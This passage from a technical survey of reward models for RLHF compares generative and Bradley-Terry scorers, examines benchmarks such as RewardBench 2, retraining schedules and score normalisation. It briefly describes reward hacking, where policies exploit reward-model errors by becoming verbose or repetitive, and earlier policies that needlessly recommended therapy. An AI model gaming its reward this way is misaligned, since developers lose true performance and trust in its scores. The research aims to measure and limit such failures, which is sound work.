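Rewarding a correct verdict doesn't ensure that the reasoning behind it is true. Chen and colleagues present RM-R1's comparison of two lists of sickle-cell disease symptoms as an example of a good judgement. RM-R1 chooses the list that the label favours, partly on the grounds that the other list includes vision loss, which its output describes as untypical of the disease. Yet eye damage is a well-known complication. The judgement still earns full reward because the program checks only the final letter.

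### Conventional and generative models on the same data

DeepSeek reports that DeepSeek-GRM, which writes out its judgements, averaged 69.9 on four benchmarks, against 68.6 for a conventional Bradley-Terry model trained from Gemma 2 on the same labels. The conventional model did better on PPE Correctness, where answers are verifiable, by 66.7% to 59.8%. DeepSeek-GRM did better on RMB, by 69.0% to 57.9%, mainly because of the questions about harmlessness.

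Even DeepSeek-GRM's small overall lead is uncertain. The Bradley-Terry model's scores on the four RewardBench sections average 87.1, but the paper gives its RewardBench result as 81.7. For another baseline, which compares pairs directly, the two figures are reversed, so two entries were probably swapped. If the section scores are in the right rows, the Bradley-Terry model averages 70.0 over the four benchmarks and the lead disappears. Whichever row is correct, the conventional model beats DeepSeek-GRM on Chat, Chat Hard and Reasoning and loses heavily on Safety.

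Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison at NVIDIA in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Their dataset contains about 40,000 human comparisons, including specialist work on science, code and 13 languages other than English. They trained the conventional models from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 with the scaled Bradley-Terry loss. They followed DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning approach for the generative models. This failed when they started from the same Llama model, so they switched to a related 49-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason before answering.

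The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, a benchmark of correct and incorrect answers to difficult questions.

| Training data | RM-Bench, conventional | RM-Bench, generative | RM-Bench, average of 32 judgements | JudgeBench, conventional | JudgeBench, generative | JudgeBench, average of 32 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of HelpSteer3-Preference | 78.5 | 82.7 | 84.0 | 68.9 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
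| English parts | 79.9 | 82.8 | 84.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 77.1 |
| Multilingual part | 82.4 | 84.2 | 85.5 | 69.4 | 72.3 | 76.3 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 68.6 | 72.0 | 75.7 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the comparison between the best models of each kind, which shows gains of 1.8 points on RM-Bench and 1.4 on JudgeBench. When the training data are the same, a single written judgement usually adds more, though on JudgeBench it adds nothing for the English parts.

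Most of the gain on RM-Bench comes from mathematics and code, where the generative models score 8 to 17 points and 5 to 10 points higher than the conventional models. On chat they score about the same or up to 9 points lower. The generative models get between 91% and 93% on mathematics whichever dataset they learn from, while the conventional models range from 74% to 85%. This suggests that much of the mathematical ability came from the starting model rather than the preference data. A fair test would also need a conventional model trained from the 49-billion-parameter reasoning model.

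The starting model may also explain why written judgements helped with mathematics at NVIDIA but not at DeepSeek, which started from a model without special training in reasoning. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, tested as a judge on 300 RewardBench items, scored 95.6% on Reasoning but only 73.3% on Safety.

Reinforcement learning alone improved both Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 (see the earlier table), so NVIDIA's failed first attempt doesn't show that every generative reward model has to start from a reasoning model. Starting from one can, however, replace distillation. Chen and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to versions of Qwen that already had extensive training on reasoning. These models scored slightly better than the full recipe at 32 billion parameters (81.5 versus 81.2), but clearly worse at 7 billion (69.2 versus 73.9).

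### Three stages for judging video with sound

VA-Judger applies the same approach to generated video with sound and splits the supervised training by difficulty. It compares two clips made from the same text and scores each from 1 to 10 on five criteria, including audio quality and how well the sound fits the picture.

Huang and colleagues first trained VA-Judger on 4,390 easy pairs of video clips, most of which combined a clip from a strong video model with one from a weak model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the judgements for these pairs, since it had agreed with people on 80% of such pairs in a pilot study. The next stage used hard pairs, in which both clips came from the same video model. Gemini agreed with people on only 60% of these, so annotators labelled all 9,146 pairs and marked which qualities had decided their choice. The team kept only the 4,436 Gemini judgements that matched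 both the annotators' choices and their reasons. Without the human labels, training from easy to hard would have ended on the least reliable labels.

In the final stage, which uses reinforcement learning, the model earns half of the reward for choosing the right clip. The other half depends on how many of the qualities the annotators marked favour that clip. A correct guess made for the wrong reasons therefore earns less than a well-founded choice, unlike in RM-R1.

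The finished model matched people's choices on 68.4% of 1,150 test pairs, compared with 57.8% for the untrained model when it wrote out the same kind of reasoning. On clips from video models absent from its training data, the figures were 63.4% and 55.0%. These results measure the three stages together, so they don't show what the split between easy and hard pairs contributes.

### What the scores look like in use

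A conventional reward model gives the same response the same score every time, to many decimal places. DeepSeek-GRM's score can change when it samples a new judgement, and because the score is one of only ten whole numbers, two responses of similar quality will often tie. When evaluating the model, Liu and colleagues broke ties at random by shuffling the responses and taking the first one with the top score.

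Adding up several judgements gives finer values. If $S_{i,j}$ is the score of response $i$ in judgement $j$, the final score is

$$S_i^*=\sum_{j=1}^{k}S_{i,j}.$$

The sum of $k$ judgements can take $9k+1$ values, or 73 for eight judgements and 289 for 32. The team also shuffles the responses before each judgement, so that a preference for the first position tends to cancel out.

Suppose the better of two responses scores one point higher in 50% of judgements, ties in 30% and scores one point lower in 20%. With random tie-breaking, the better response wins 65% of the time with one judgement and 85% of the time with eight independent judgements combined. The chance of a tie falls from 30% to about 10%.

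Gains in practice are much smaller, with DeepSeek-GRM's average over the four benchmarks rising from 67.9 with one sampled judgement to 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. The model must therefore repeat many of its errors across judgements. If it favours the wrong response in most judgements, averaging more of them makes the wrong result more likely.

Reinforcement learning seems to make averaging over sampled judgements more useful. With one sampled judgement, the model trained only on supervised judgements scored 67.8, almost the same as the full model. With eight, it scored 69.3, which was 1.3 points below the full model.

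Liu and colleagues improved the results further by training a second, conventional reward model to predict whether a judgement is correct. Summing only the half of the judgements that it rated highest raised the average to 72.0 with eight samples and 72.8 with 32.

Summing judgements ranks responses in the same order as averaging them, but makes the differences between scores much larger. If two responses differ by half a point on average over 32 judgements, their sums differ by 16. In reinforcement learning with a penalty and $\beta=1$, a difference of 0.5 makes the better response 1.6 times as likely as the worse one, while a difference of 16 makes it almost nine million times as likely. A developer who changes the number of judgements should therefore use the average or normalise the scores for each prompt, although neither step turns rating points into log odds.

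The absolute scores are harder to interpret because DeepSeek-GRM reads all the responses to a prompt together. The same response may get a 7 beside a poor alternative and a 5 beside an excellent one. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on RMB hardly changed when the model saw a whole list of responses instead of two at a time, but that accuracy measures how often the model picks the best response, not whether a response's score stays the same.

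One of their tests, ReaLMistake, does compare scores across prompts. It has one response per prompt, some with errors, and measures how often a response without errors scores higher than one with errors. Guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-GRM reached 72.2%, or 74.4% with eight judgements, compared with 69.3% for the Bradley-Terry model. Its scores are therefore somewhat comparable across prompts, but a single threshold would still misclassify many responses.

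RM-R1's choices give even less information, because they show only which of two responses the model prefers. A developer needs at least 15 comparisons to find the best of 16 responses, and the winner may still be poor. Sampling many judgements of one pair gives a proportion, such as 24 votes out of 32 for response A. This measures how consistently the model chooses A, not how many people would prefer it.

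### The cost of a written judgement

A conventional reward model processes the text once, which takes about as much computation as generating one token. A written judgement can take hundreds of tokens. Wang and colleagues estimate that a generative score takes more than 100 times as much computation as a conventional one, so an average of 32 judgements takes more than 3,200 times as much. Shorter judgements save computation but lose accuracy. RM-R1 improved as Chen and colleagues raised its token limit in steps from 512 to 8,192.

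Running steps in parallel reduces waiting time but not computation. DeepSeek-GRM can write eight judgements at once, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the policy could generate its next batch of responses while the reward model judges the current one. That next batch would come from a policy that has not yet learned from the current scores.

Liu and colleagues also compared sampling more judgements with using a larger model. On RewardBench, the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM scored 88.5% with 32 judgements, and a 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4% with one. But the larger version was trained without reinforcement learning and on only 50,000 selected judgements. It also uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, so the smaller model's 32 judgements may well require more computation than the larger model's one.

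Wang and colleagues consider generative reward models much less practical for reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every sampled response, and recommend them for small evaluations. They trained their policies with conventional reward models. The reward model trained on the English parts of the data raised Llama 3.3's score on Arena Hard from 62.4% to 87.0%. The one trained on the multilingual part raised it only to 69.8%, although it was 2.5 points more accurate on RM-Bench. The two runs also used different prompts, but a gap this large is a reason to check that the policy improves before using a hundred times the resources for a few points on a benchmark.

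## Testing a stage, and retraining when the scored model changes

None of the teams described so far compared its staged recipe with all the obvious alternatives. If a developer trains a reward model on dataset A and then on dataset B, five training runs starting from the same language model would show what the stages contribute.

| Run | What a comparison with "A, then B" shows |
|---|---|
| A, then B | (the staged recipe itself) |
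| B, then A | Whether the order matters |
| A and B mixed in one run | Whether separating the data helps at all |
| B only | What the first stage adds |
| A only | What the second stage adds |

All five runs should use the same amount of computation. The runs on a single dataset can match the others only by repeating their data, which risks overfitting, so their single-pass results are worth reporting too. Staged recipes often lower the learning rate for the second stage, as Cohere's did, and a mixed run at a constant rate would then differ from the staged run in learning rate as well as data order. If the stages use different losses, the mixed run should apply both throughout. Each recipe should also get the same number of tuning attempts, because the best of twelve runs tends to beat the best of three even when the recipes are equally good.

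A developer then needs to repeat each run with several random seeds, which change the order of the data and the starting weights of the new output layer. The two reward models that Malik and colleagues trained with the same listed settings differed by 0.9 points, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 between runs. If RewardBench scores vary as much, the developer would need about seven runs of each recipe for a gain of 0.7 points, the size of NVIDIA's, to reach two standard errors. This estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only two runs, but most of the papers above report a single run of each recipe.

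Published work also tends to omit the mixed run, which can be hard to beat. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the Tulu pairs, on the Skywork pairs and on both together. Starting from Qwen 2.5, their best models scored 63.7, 64.5 and 73.3 respectively on RewardBench 2. If a team trained on the Tulu pairs first, then on the Skywork pairs, and reached 70, it could report a gain of more than six points from the second stage even though a mixed run would have scored higher. The starting model matters as much as the data. With both sets of pairs, reward models built on the pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B reached 64.9, and those built on its instruction-tuned version reached 72.8. Comparisons between papers that start from different language models are therefore weak evidence about the effect of stages.

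### What RewardBench 2 tests

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (whether a response answers the question asked) and ties. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users, so they are less likely to have appeared in a reward model's training data. One response out of four is correct, so guessing scores 25%. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

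The ties domain is the only one where the mark depends on more than the order of the scores. Each of its 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", has several right answers. A reward model earns part of the mark by scoring every right answer above every wrong one. It earns the rest if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest right answers. For example, scores of 2.6 for red, 2.2 for green and 1.5 for brown pass both tests. If brown scored 2.0, the model would pass only the first test, because the gap between green and brown (0.2) would be smaller than the gap between red and green (0.4).

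This tests the relative size of score differences within a prompt. It can't show whether those differences are accurate log odds, because doubling all the scores doesn't change the test result. It is also no better than the original benchmark for checking a threshold.

### Choosing responses and training policies

To see whether benchmark scores predict usefulness, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven tests. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

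The setting favoured a high correlation. The researchers used responses from a fairly weak language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, because stronger ones answered so many questions correctly that the choice among 16 responses mattered less. They also included some very poor reward models. Among the 17 for which they give full results, the correlation is 0.92, but it falls to 0.66 without the three that they deliberately trained on reversed labels. The benchmark is therefore better at separating bad reward models from decent ones than at ranking decent ones, and testing an extra training stage usually means comparing decent ones.

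Malik and colleagues then used the same 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. Each policy started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu lineage, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, with reversed labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
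| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Tulu lineage, Skywork pairs only | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

In the first row, the reward models' benchmark scores span almost 19 points, but the scores of the resulting policies span only 1.2. The lowest-scoring reward model in that row, which was trained for three passes at the highest learning rate, produced a slightly better policy than the highest-scoring one. A stage may therefore raise the benchmark score by several points without improving the policy.

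The third row shows the effect of a mismatch between reward model and policy. Two reward models were trained for one pass on the same data at the same learning rate. The one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored higher on the benchmark than the one built on Tulu (72.9 against 67.9) and was better at choosing among 16 responses. But the policy trained with it scored only 54.5, against 60.4 for the policy trained with the Tulu version. A second run with the Llama version gave 55.8, and weakening the penalty for drift did not remove the difference. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 share pre-trained weights, so a difference in later training was enough to produce this effect.

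Malik and colleagues recommend copying a good reward model's recipe instead of its weights. A developer who downloads a reward model such as WorldPM to skip the first stage of training also inherits its lineage, and so could get a higher benchmark score but a worse policy. The evidence is narrow, however, because every policy started from the same Tulu model. Training a Llama policy with both kinds of reward model would show whether matching lineages matters or whether the Llama-based reward models simply work badly with PPO.

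Other studies have found similar gaps. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced the PPE benchmark, reports a negative correlation between top models' RewardBench scores and the results of reinforcement learning. In *R-Align* (2026), two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had comparable accuracy on three benchmarks. Rewards rose steadily when each was used to train a Qwen3-8B policy, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the other's performance collapsed. Qwen3-14B is from the same model family as the policy, which fits Malik and colleagues' finding, though two runs are too few to establish why it worked better.

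Part of the problem is that accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors are harmless to reinforcement learning or even help it, and proposes versions of accuracy that weight errors by the harm they do. These versions usually predicted policy quality better for Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, but the correlation could still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports a much higher correlation with best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks. A test close to the intended use seems more informative than a general one, but for reinforcement learning the safest test of a new stage is still to train a policy with and without it.

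### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from their PPO runs, which hides any decline later in training. Such declines are common. Liu and colleagues explain in their statistical survey that a reward model learns from one distribution of responses, but optimisation then moves the policy to another, where the reward model may be inaccurate even if it fits the original data well. The policy may become repetitive or verbose because the reward model overrates such responses. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

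Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by letting a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human annotators. They trained other reward models on its labels, optimised policies against those, and used the gold model to measure the true reward. As optimisation continued, the learned score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve

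$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the learned reward model. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, for instance, the gain peaks at 1.8 when $d$ is about 4.5 and has fallen to 0.8 by $d=10$.

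Human labels lead to a similar pattern. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of the two. The two models gave the policy similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust. This test probably understates the problem, because both halves came from the same annotators and the test can't detect errors the two models share.

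In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much additional labels can postpone the decline. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs, trained smaller reward models on them, and recorded the highest gold score each reached when selecting from up to 8,192 responses. The peak gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of pairs. The same law held when they reweighted the responses to imitate reinforcement learning with a penalty.

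Returns therefore diminish steeply. By that law, gaining as much again as the increase from 600 to 300,000 pairs provided would take about 1.2 billion pairs. This figure is unreliable, because a law based on $\log M$ fits the smallest reward model almost equally well and gives 150 million. Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit of the same form and conclude that developers should let the permitted KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

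The proof assumes that nobody uses information about the rewards to choose which responses to compare. This assumption fails in retraining, because the new pairs come from a policy that has already learned to produce high-scoring responses.

### Weekly updates at Anthropic

In an early example of such retraining, Bai and colleagues trained the best policy they could, let crowdworkers talk to it and compare its responses, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies on the result. They repeated this roughly every week for about five weeks. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, they gave the crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once. Each update was strictly a fresh mixed run rather than a further training stage, because they trained a new reward model instead of continuing from the last one's weights.

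The helpfulness data came in three tranches. The first had 44,000 comparisons of responses from the initial language model. The second had 52,000, mostly of responses that an early reward model had picked as the best of 16, and the third had 22,000 of responses from the weekly policies. The final reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs was 74%, 70% and 67% respectively. Accuracy declined because better policies produce responses that are closer in quality and harder to tell apart. All three figures come from the same reward model, so the decline doesn't show that retraining made it worse.

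To separate the effect of newer data from the effect of more data, the team trained one reward model on the first tranche and another on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three tranches. Both models used the same total number of comparisons, and all other settings were the same. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the reward model that used the mixture. This is one of the few well-controlled tests of retraining, though it doesn't separate the contribution of the weekly policies from that of the second tranche. Crowdworkers may also have labelled the newer data more carefully, because the team thought they had probably improved over the project.

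Even with weekly updates, the policies' progress, as judged by crowdworkers, did not match what the reward model's scores predicted. Another failure came from the labelling task. To produce the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses and then chose the more harmful of two. The reward model learned what to avoid, but its training data contained few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. At an earlier stage of the project, policies trained this way had recommended therapy to users who expressed even slight displeasure. More labels of the same kind would not have helped, so the researchers trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts and planned to ask crowdworkers for the best response in future.

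### Annotation batches for Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes a similar process on a larger scale. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, using the latest chat models to write the responses, and trained five successive versions of the chat model. It started its reward models from chat-model checkpoints so that the reward model would have the same knowledge as the chat model and would not favour invented facts. This also meant that the two models shared a lineage. Malik and colleagues measured the harm from a mismatch two years later.

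Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. Accuracy generally rose as the batches accumulated and had not levelled off by the end. The final helpfulness reward model was right on 63.2% of all held-out helpfulness comparisons, 80.7% of those where annotators called one response significantly better, and 54.7% of those where the difference was negligible. Each batch made the training data both larger and more recent, so the rise doesn't show how much recency contributed.

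Meta's third chat model learned only from the second one's responses and became worse at writing rhymes. Meta fixed this by adding the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data. The forgetting occurred in the policy, but a reward model trained further on only the newest batch of comparisons could also forget, which is a reason to keep older comparisons in the mixture.

### What retraining can repair

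Gao and colleagues' formula suggests how much retraining might help. Suppose a developer covers the same distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model each time. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

With the numbers above and $d=10$, four rounds raise the gain from 0.8 to 6.3. The assumptions can't hold indefinitely, because they imply that the true reward grows without limit as rounds are added. The term $\alpha d$ also stays the same for any number of rounds. Gao and colleagues associate it with losses such as those caused by random error in the scores, which a new reward model will also have. The formula also doesn't cover biases that annotators bring to every batch, because their fresh labels would train the same mistake into each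 new reward model.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF in AlpacaFarm, a simulated setting that allows learned rewards to be compared with the true one. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. However, policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Retraining the reward model corrects the scores, but the policy may keep behaviour it learned from the old ones.

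### More frequent updates

Collecting new human labels every week is expensive, and several recent methods update the reward model without them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reuses the original comparisons but gives more weight to those whose responses the current policy is more likely to produce. The reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's current responses, and the policy reaches a higher final reward than with standard PPO. The method can only reweight existing pairs, so it should help least when the policy starts producing responses unlike any in those pairs.

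*Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) alternates between training the policy and training the reward model. The reward model scores the evidence that the policy extracts from a long document, and the developers then fine-tune the reward model on the judgements that agree with whether the final answer was correct. This supplies new training data without annotators, but only for questions with checkable answers. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the policy is a generative reward model, and a second reward model scores its written critiques. Each training iteration updates the second model before the first, so that the scores keep up with the changing critiques.

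Updating on a fixed schedule can waste computation. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains a policy together with a model that writes scoring rubrics. It switches to training the rubric writer when the rubrics repeatedly give all responses to a prompt nearly the same reward, and switches back to the policy when the rubrics stop improving.

All these updates change the scores as well as their accuracy. A retrained reward model has its own zero point, so if a policy's average score rises from 2.1 to 3.4 after an update, the policy may not have improved. When Bai and colleagues compared the accuracy of several reward models above a given score, they first shifted each model's scores to the same average on the test data. The differences between scores may also grow or shrink, which alters the effect of the penalty for drift. Any scale or threshold fitted to the old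 scores needs refitting after each update.

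## Normalising the scores

Developers can also change the scores without changing the reward model's weights. Normalisation is any transformation that puts raw scores on a common scale before they are used. Every method discards some of the information in the scores, so the choice of method depends on which differences between scores are meaningful.

Suppose a policy writes four responses to each of two prompts. The reward model scores the responses to prompt A at 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the responses to prompt B at −3, −4, −5 and −6. The gaps between scores are the same for both prompts, but each response to B scores 5 points lower than its counterpart for A.

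### One transformation for all prompts

The simplest method subtracts the same constant from every score:

$$r'=r-c.$$

In *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and chose $c$ so that the reference summaries in their dataset scored 0 on average. Ouyang and colleagues did the same for InstructGPT, using the contractors' example answers. If the reference answers score 1 for prompt A and −4 for prompt B, their average is −1.5. Subtracting this from every score gives A's responses 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and B's −1.5, −2.5, −3.5 and −4.5. A score of 0 now corresponds to the average reference score. The subtraction changes only the overall level of the scores, which comparisons don't determine.

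Pooled normalisation uses the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of all the scores, whichever prompt they belong to:

$$r'=\frac{r-\mu}{s}.$$

In the example, $\mu=-2$ and $s=2.74$. A's responses get 1.46, 1.10, 0.73 and 0.37, all above zero, and B's get −0.37, −0.73, −1.10 and −1.46, all below. Normalising is meant to keep rewards at a steady size, so that one learning rate and one penalty for drift suit different reward models.

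This discards the unit of the scores as well as their level. A gap of 1, which was one unit of log odds, becomes 0.37. With $\beta=1$, the raw scores make A's best response 20 times as likely as its worst if the two start out equally likely, while the pooled scores make it only 3 times as likely. The new unit also depends on which prompts are in the pool, because a prompt with extreme scores increases $s$ and shrinks the gaps for all the other prompts.

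Meta's Llama 2 team used a variant. Their reward scores had passed through the logistic function, $p=\sigma(r)$, so the team first reversed it and then whitened the result, which means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation:

$$r'=\frac{\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\mu}{s}.$$

Reversing the logistic function before whitening matters because the function compresses some gaps between scores more than others. It turns A's scores into 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, and B's into 0.047, 0.018, 0.007 and 0.002. The gap between best and worst is 0.61 for A and 0.045 for B, although the raw scores imply equally strong preferences in both cases. Taking the log odds restores the equal gaps, and whitening then gives the pooled scores above. Meta's stated aims were to improve stability and balance the reward properly against the penalty.

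### Normalising each prompt separately

GRPO uses the mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $s_x$ of the responses to one prompt:

$$r'_i=\frac{r_i-\mu_x}{s_x}.$$

The means are 0.5 for A and −4.5 for B, and both standard deviations are 1.12. The normalised scores for both prompts are therefore 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. (Software that divides the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four gives ±1.16 and ±0.39.) In *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues applied this formula to the scores of their learned reward model.

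The method removes any offset between prompts, but it also removes differences in how widely the scores for each prompt are spread. If the responses to a third prompt scored 0.002, 0.001, 0 and −0.001, they would get the same four values as A's, although their original scores are practically equal.

Subtracting the mean without dividing avoids this. Both prompts then get 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and the third prompt's scores stay tiny. The leave-one-out version, which NVIDIA used with REINFORCE, subtracts the average score of the other responses, so A's best response gets 2 instead of 1.5. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the two versions differ only by a constant factor, here 4/3, which changing the learning rate can offset.

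### Does the offset mean anything?

Pooled normalisation places every response to A above every response to B, while per-prompt normalisation removes the gap between the two prompts. Which is better depends on why B's scores are 5 points lower. B may be a hard problem that the policy got wrong four times. A filter for training data should then keep A's responses and reject B's, but per-prompt normalisation would remove the score difference it needs to do so. Or the 5 points may be an arbitrary constant that comparisons leave undetermined, in which case a filter on pooled scores would reject B's responses without good reason.

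Reinforcement learning with a penalty is less sensitive to a leftover offset, which can't change the best policy but can make training noisier. If the scores are pooled and not corrected further, every sampled response to A gets a positive reward, so the update makes all of them more likely, including the worst. The offset's effect on the updates cancels out only over many samples.

The average score of responses to a prompt can be at least partly predicted from the prompt itself. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) had five language models each write 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts, then averaged the scores that a Bradley-Terry reward model gave each model's responses to each prompt. They fitted a linear formula that predicts this average from a numerical representation of the prompt alone. On new prompts,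 the formula explained between 46% and 59% of the variation, depending on the language model, and between 19% and 50% within a single category, such as mathematics or code.

One explanation the researchers offer is that reward models train on many prompts with only a few responses each, which may push the network towards a single scale for all prompts. Score levels would then be more trustworthy than the loss guarantees. But an arbitrary offset that varies smoothly with the subject of the prompt would be just as predictable. Hasanaliyev and colleagues also successfully used the predictions to send each prompt to a suitable language model. This doesn't show whether scores share a scale across prompts, because it compares models on the same prompt, where any offset cancels. To find out what B's lower level means, a developer has to check average scores against something with a fixed meaning,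 such as human ratings or the share of correct answers.

### The gap to a reference response

A second response to the same prompt can serve as a zero point for that prompt. If a new response scores $r$ and the reference response scores $r_{\text{ref}}$, then $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ is the predicted probability that people prefer the new response. The subtraction cancels any constant added to all the scores for that prompt. If the references score 1 for prompt A and −4 for prompt B, the responses to both prompts get 0.73, 0.50, 0.27 and 0.12.

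Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a reward from this probability. They call a response good if people would prefer it to the reference. At $\beta=1$, they want the policy to multiply the starting model's probability of each response by the probability that the response is good. Since the best policy multiplies it by $\exp(r'/\beta)$, the reward has to be the logarithm:

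$$r'=\log\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}}).$$

If people would prefer two responses to the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, the responses' raw scores differ by 2.3. Training on raw scores therefore multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by about ten, although few people would notice the difference if the reference is already good. Training on the transformed reward multiplies it by only 1.01. Far below the reference, the transformed reward falls at almost the same rate as the raw score, so training still strongly pushes the policy to improve bad responses.

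The reference therefore marks the point where improvement starts to count for less. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model and aimed for the 85th percentile of their scores. To estimate it, they trained two small predictors, one for the mean and one for the standard deviation of a prompt's scores, and calculated the reference from a normal distribution with those values.

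Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the probability itself and average it over $M$ reference responses:

$$r'=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}}^{m}).$$

The two versions flatten out in much the same way above the reference. Below it they differ, because the probability can't fall under 0, while its logarithm has no lower limit. The probability therefore hardly distinguishes between bad responses and terrible ones. For example, a response that scores 20 points below the reference gets a reward of practically 0 with the probability and −20 with the logarithm.

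Neither version works properly without the reference, because a curved function applied to raw scores treats prompts differently according to their undetermined constants. The raw gap between the best and worst responses is the same for A and B, but $\log\sigma(r)$ puts A's responses 1.2 apart and B's 3.0 apart. With $\beta=1$, A's best response becomes 3.3 times as likely as its worst, and B's becomes 19 times as likely. The reference is also only a relative zero point, so if the starting model fails completely on B, a response can beat the reference and still be poor.

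### Ranks

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, replace each score by its rank among responses from the reference policy, which is the model before reinforcement learning:

$$C(x,y)=P\big(r(x,z)<r(x,y)\big)+\tfrac12 P\big(r(x,z)=r(x,y)\big),$$

where $z$ is a random response from that model. If the four responses in the example are themselves the sample, A's best beats three of them and ties with itself, which gives 3.5/4, or 0.88. The others get 0.63, 0.38 and 0.13, and so do B's. With a large sample, the reference policy's own responses spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt.

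Ranks are insensitive to outliers. If A's best response scored 20 instead of 2, its rank would stay the same. Per-prompt normalisation would then give 1.73, −0.46, −0.58 and −0.69, so one inflated score would nearly erase the differences among the other three responses. However, ranks space responses of almost equal quality as far apart as responses of very different quality.

With this method, reinforcement learning only needs a reward model that ranks the responses to each prompt correctly, as best-of-$N$ sampling does. If no two responses tie, best-of-$N$ selects a response with a probability proportional to $\pi(y\mid x)\,C(x,y)^{N-1}$, where $\pi$ is the reference policy. Reinforcement learning with the reward $\log C$ and a penalty strength of $\beta=1/(N-1)$ leads to exactly the same probabilities.

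The method requires extra sampling. Balashankar and colleagues drew 100 responses per training prompt, and their error bound implies with 95% confidence that every estimated rank for a prompt lies within 0.14 of the true one. They trained policies with $C$ as the reward and compared them with policies from several established methods at equal distances from the starting model. Their policies won more often than the others on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and about equally often on summaries. The judge was a larger reward model that agreed with human labels about 77% of the time, so the comparison is less direct than one with human judges.

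The researchers also adapted the ranks to how a developer will use the policy. If the developer plans to sample four responses and keep the best, occasional excellent responses matter more than a good average. For this case, they used a reward of $e^{10C}$, which rises steeply near the top. It raised win rates over the best competing method by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summaries.

### What changes the normalised scores

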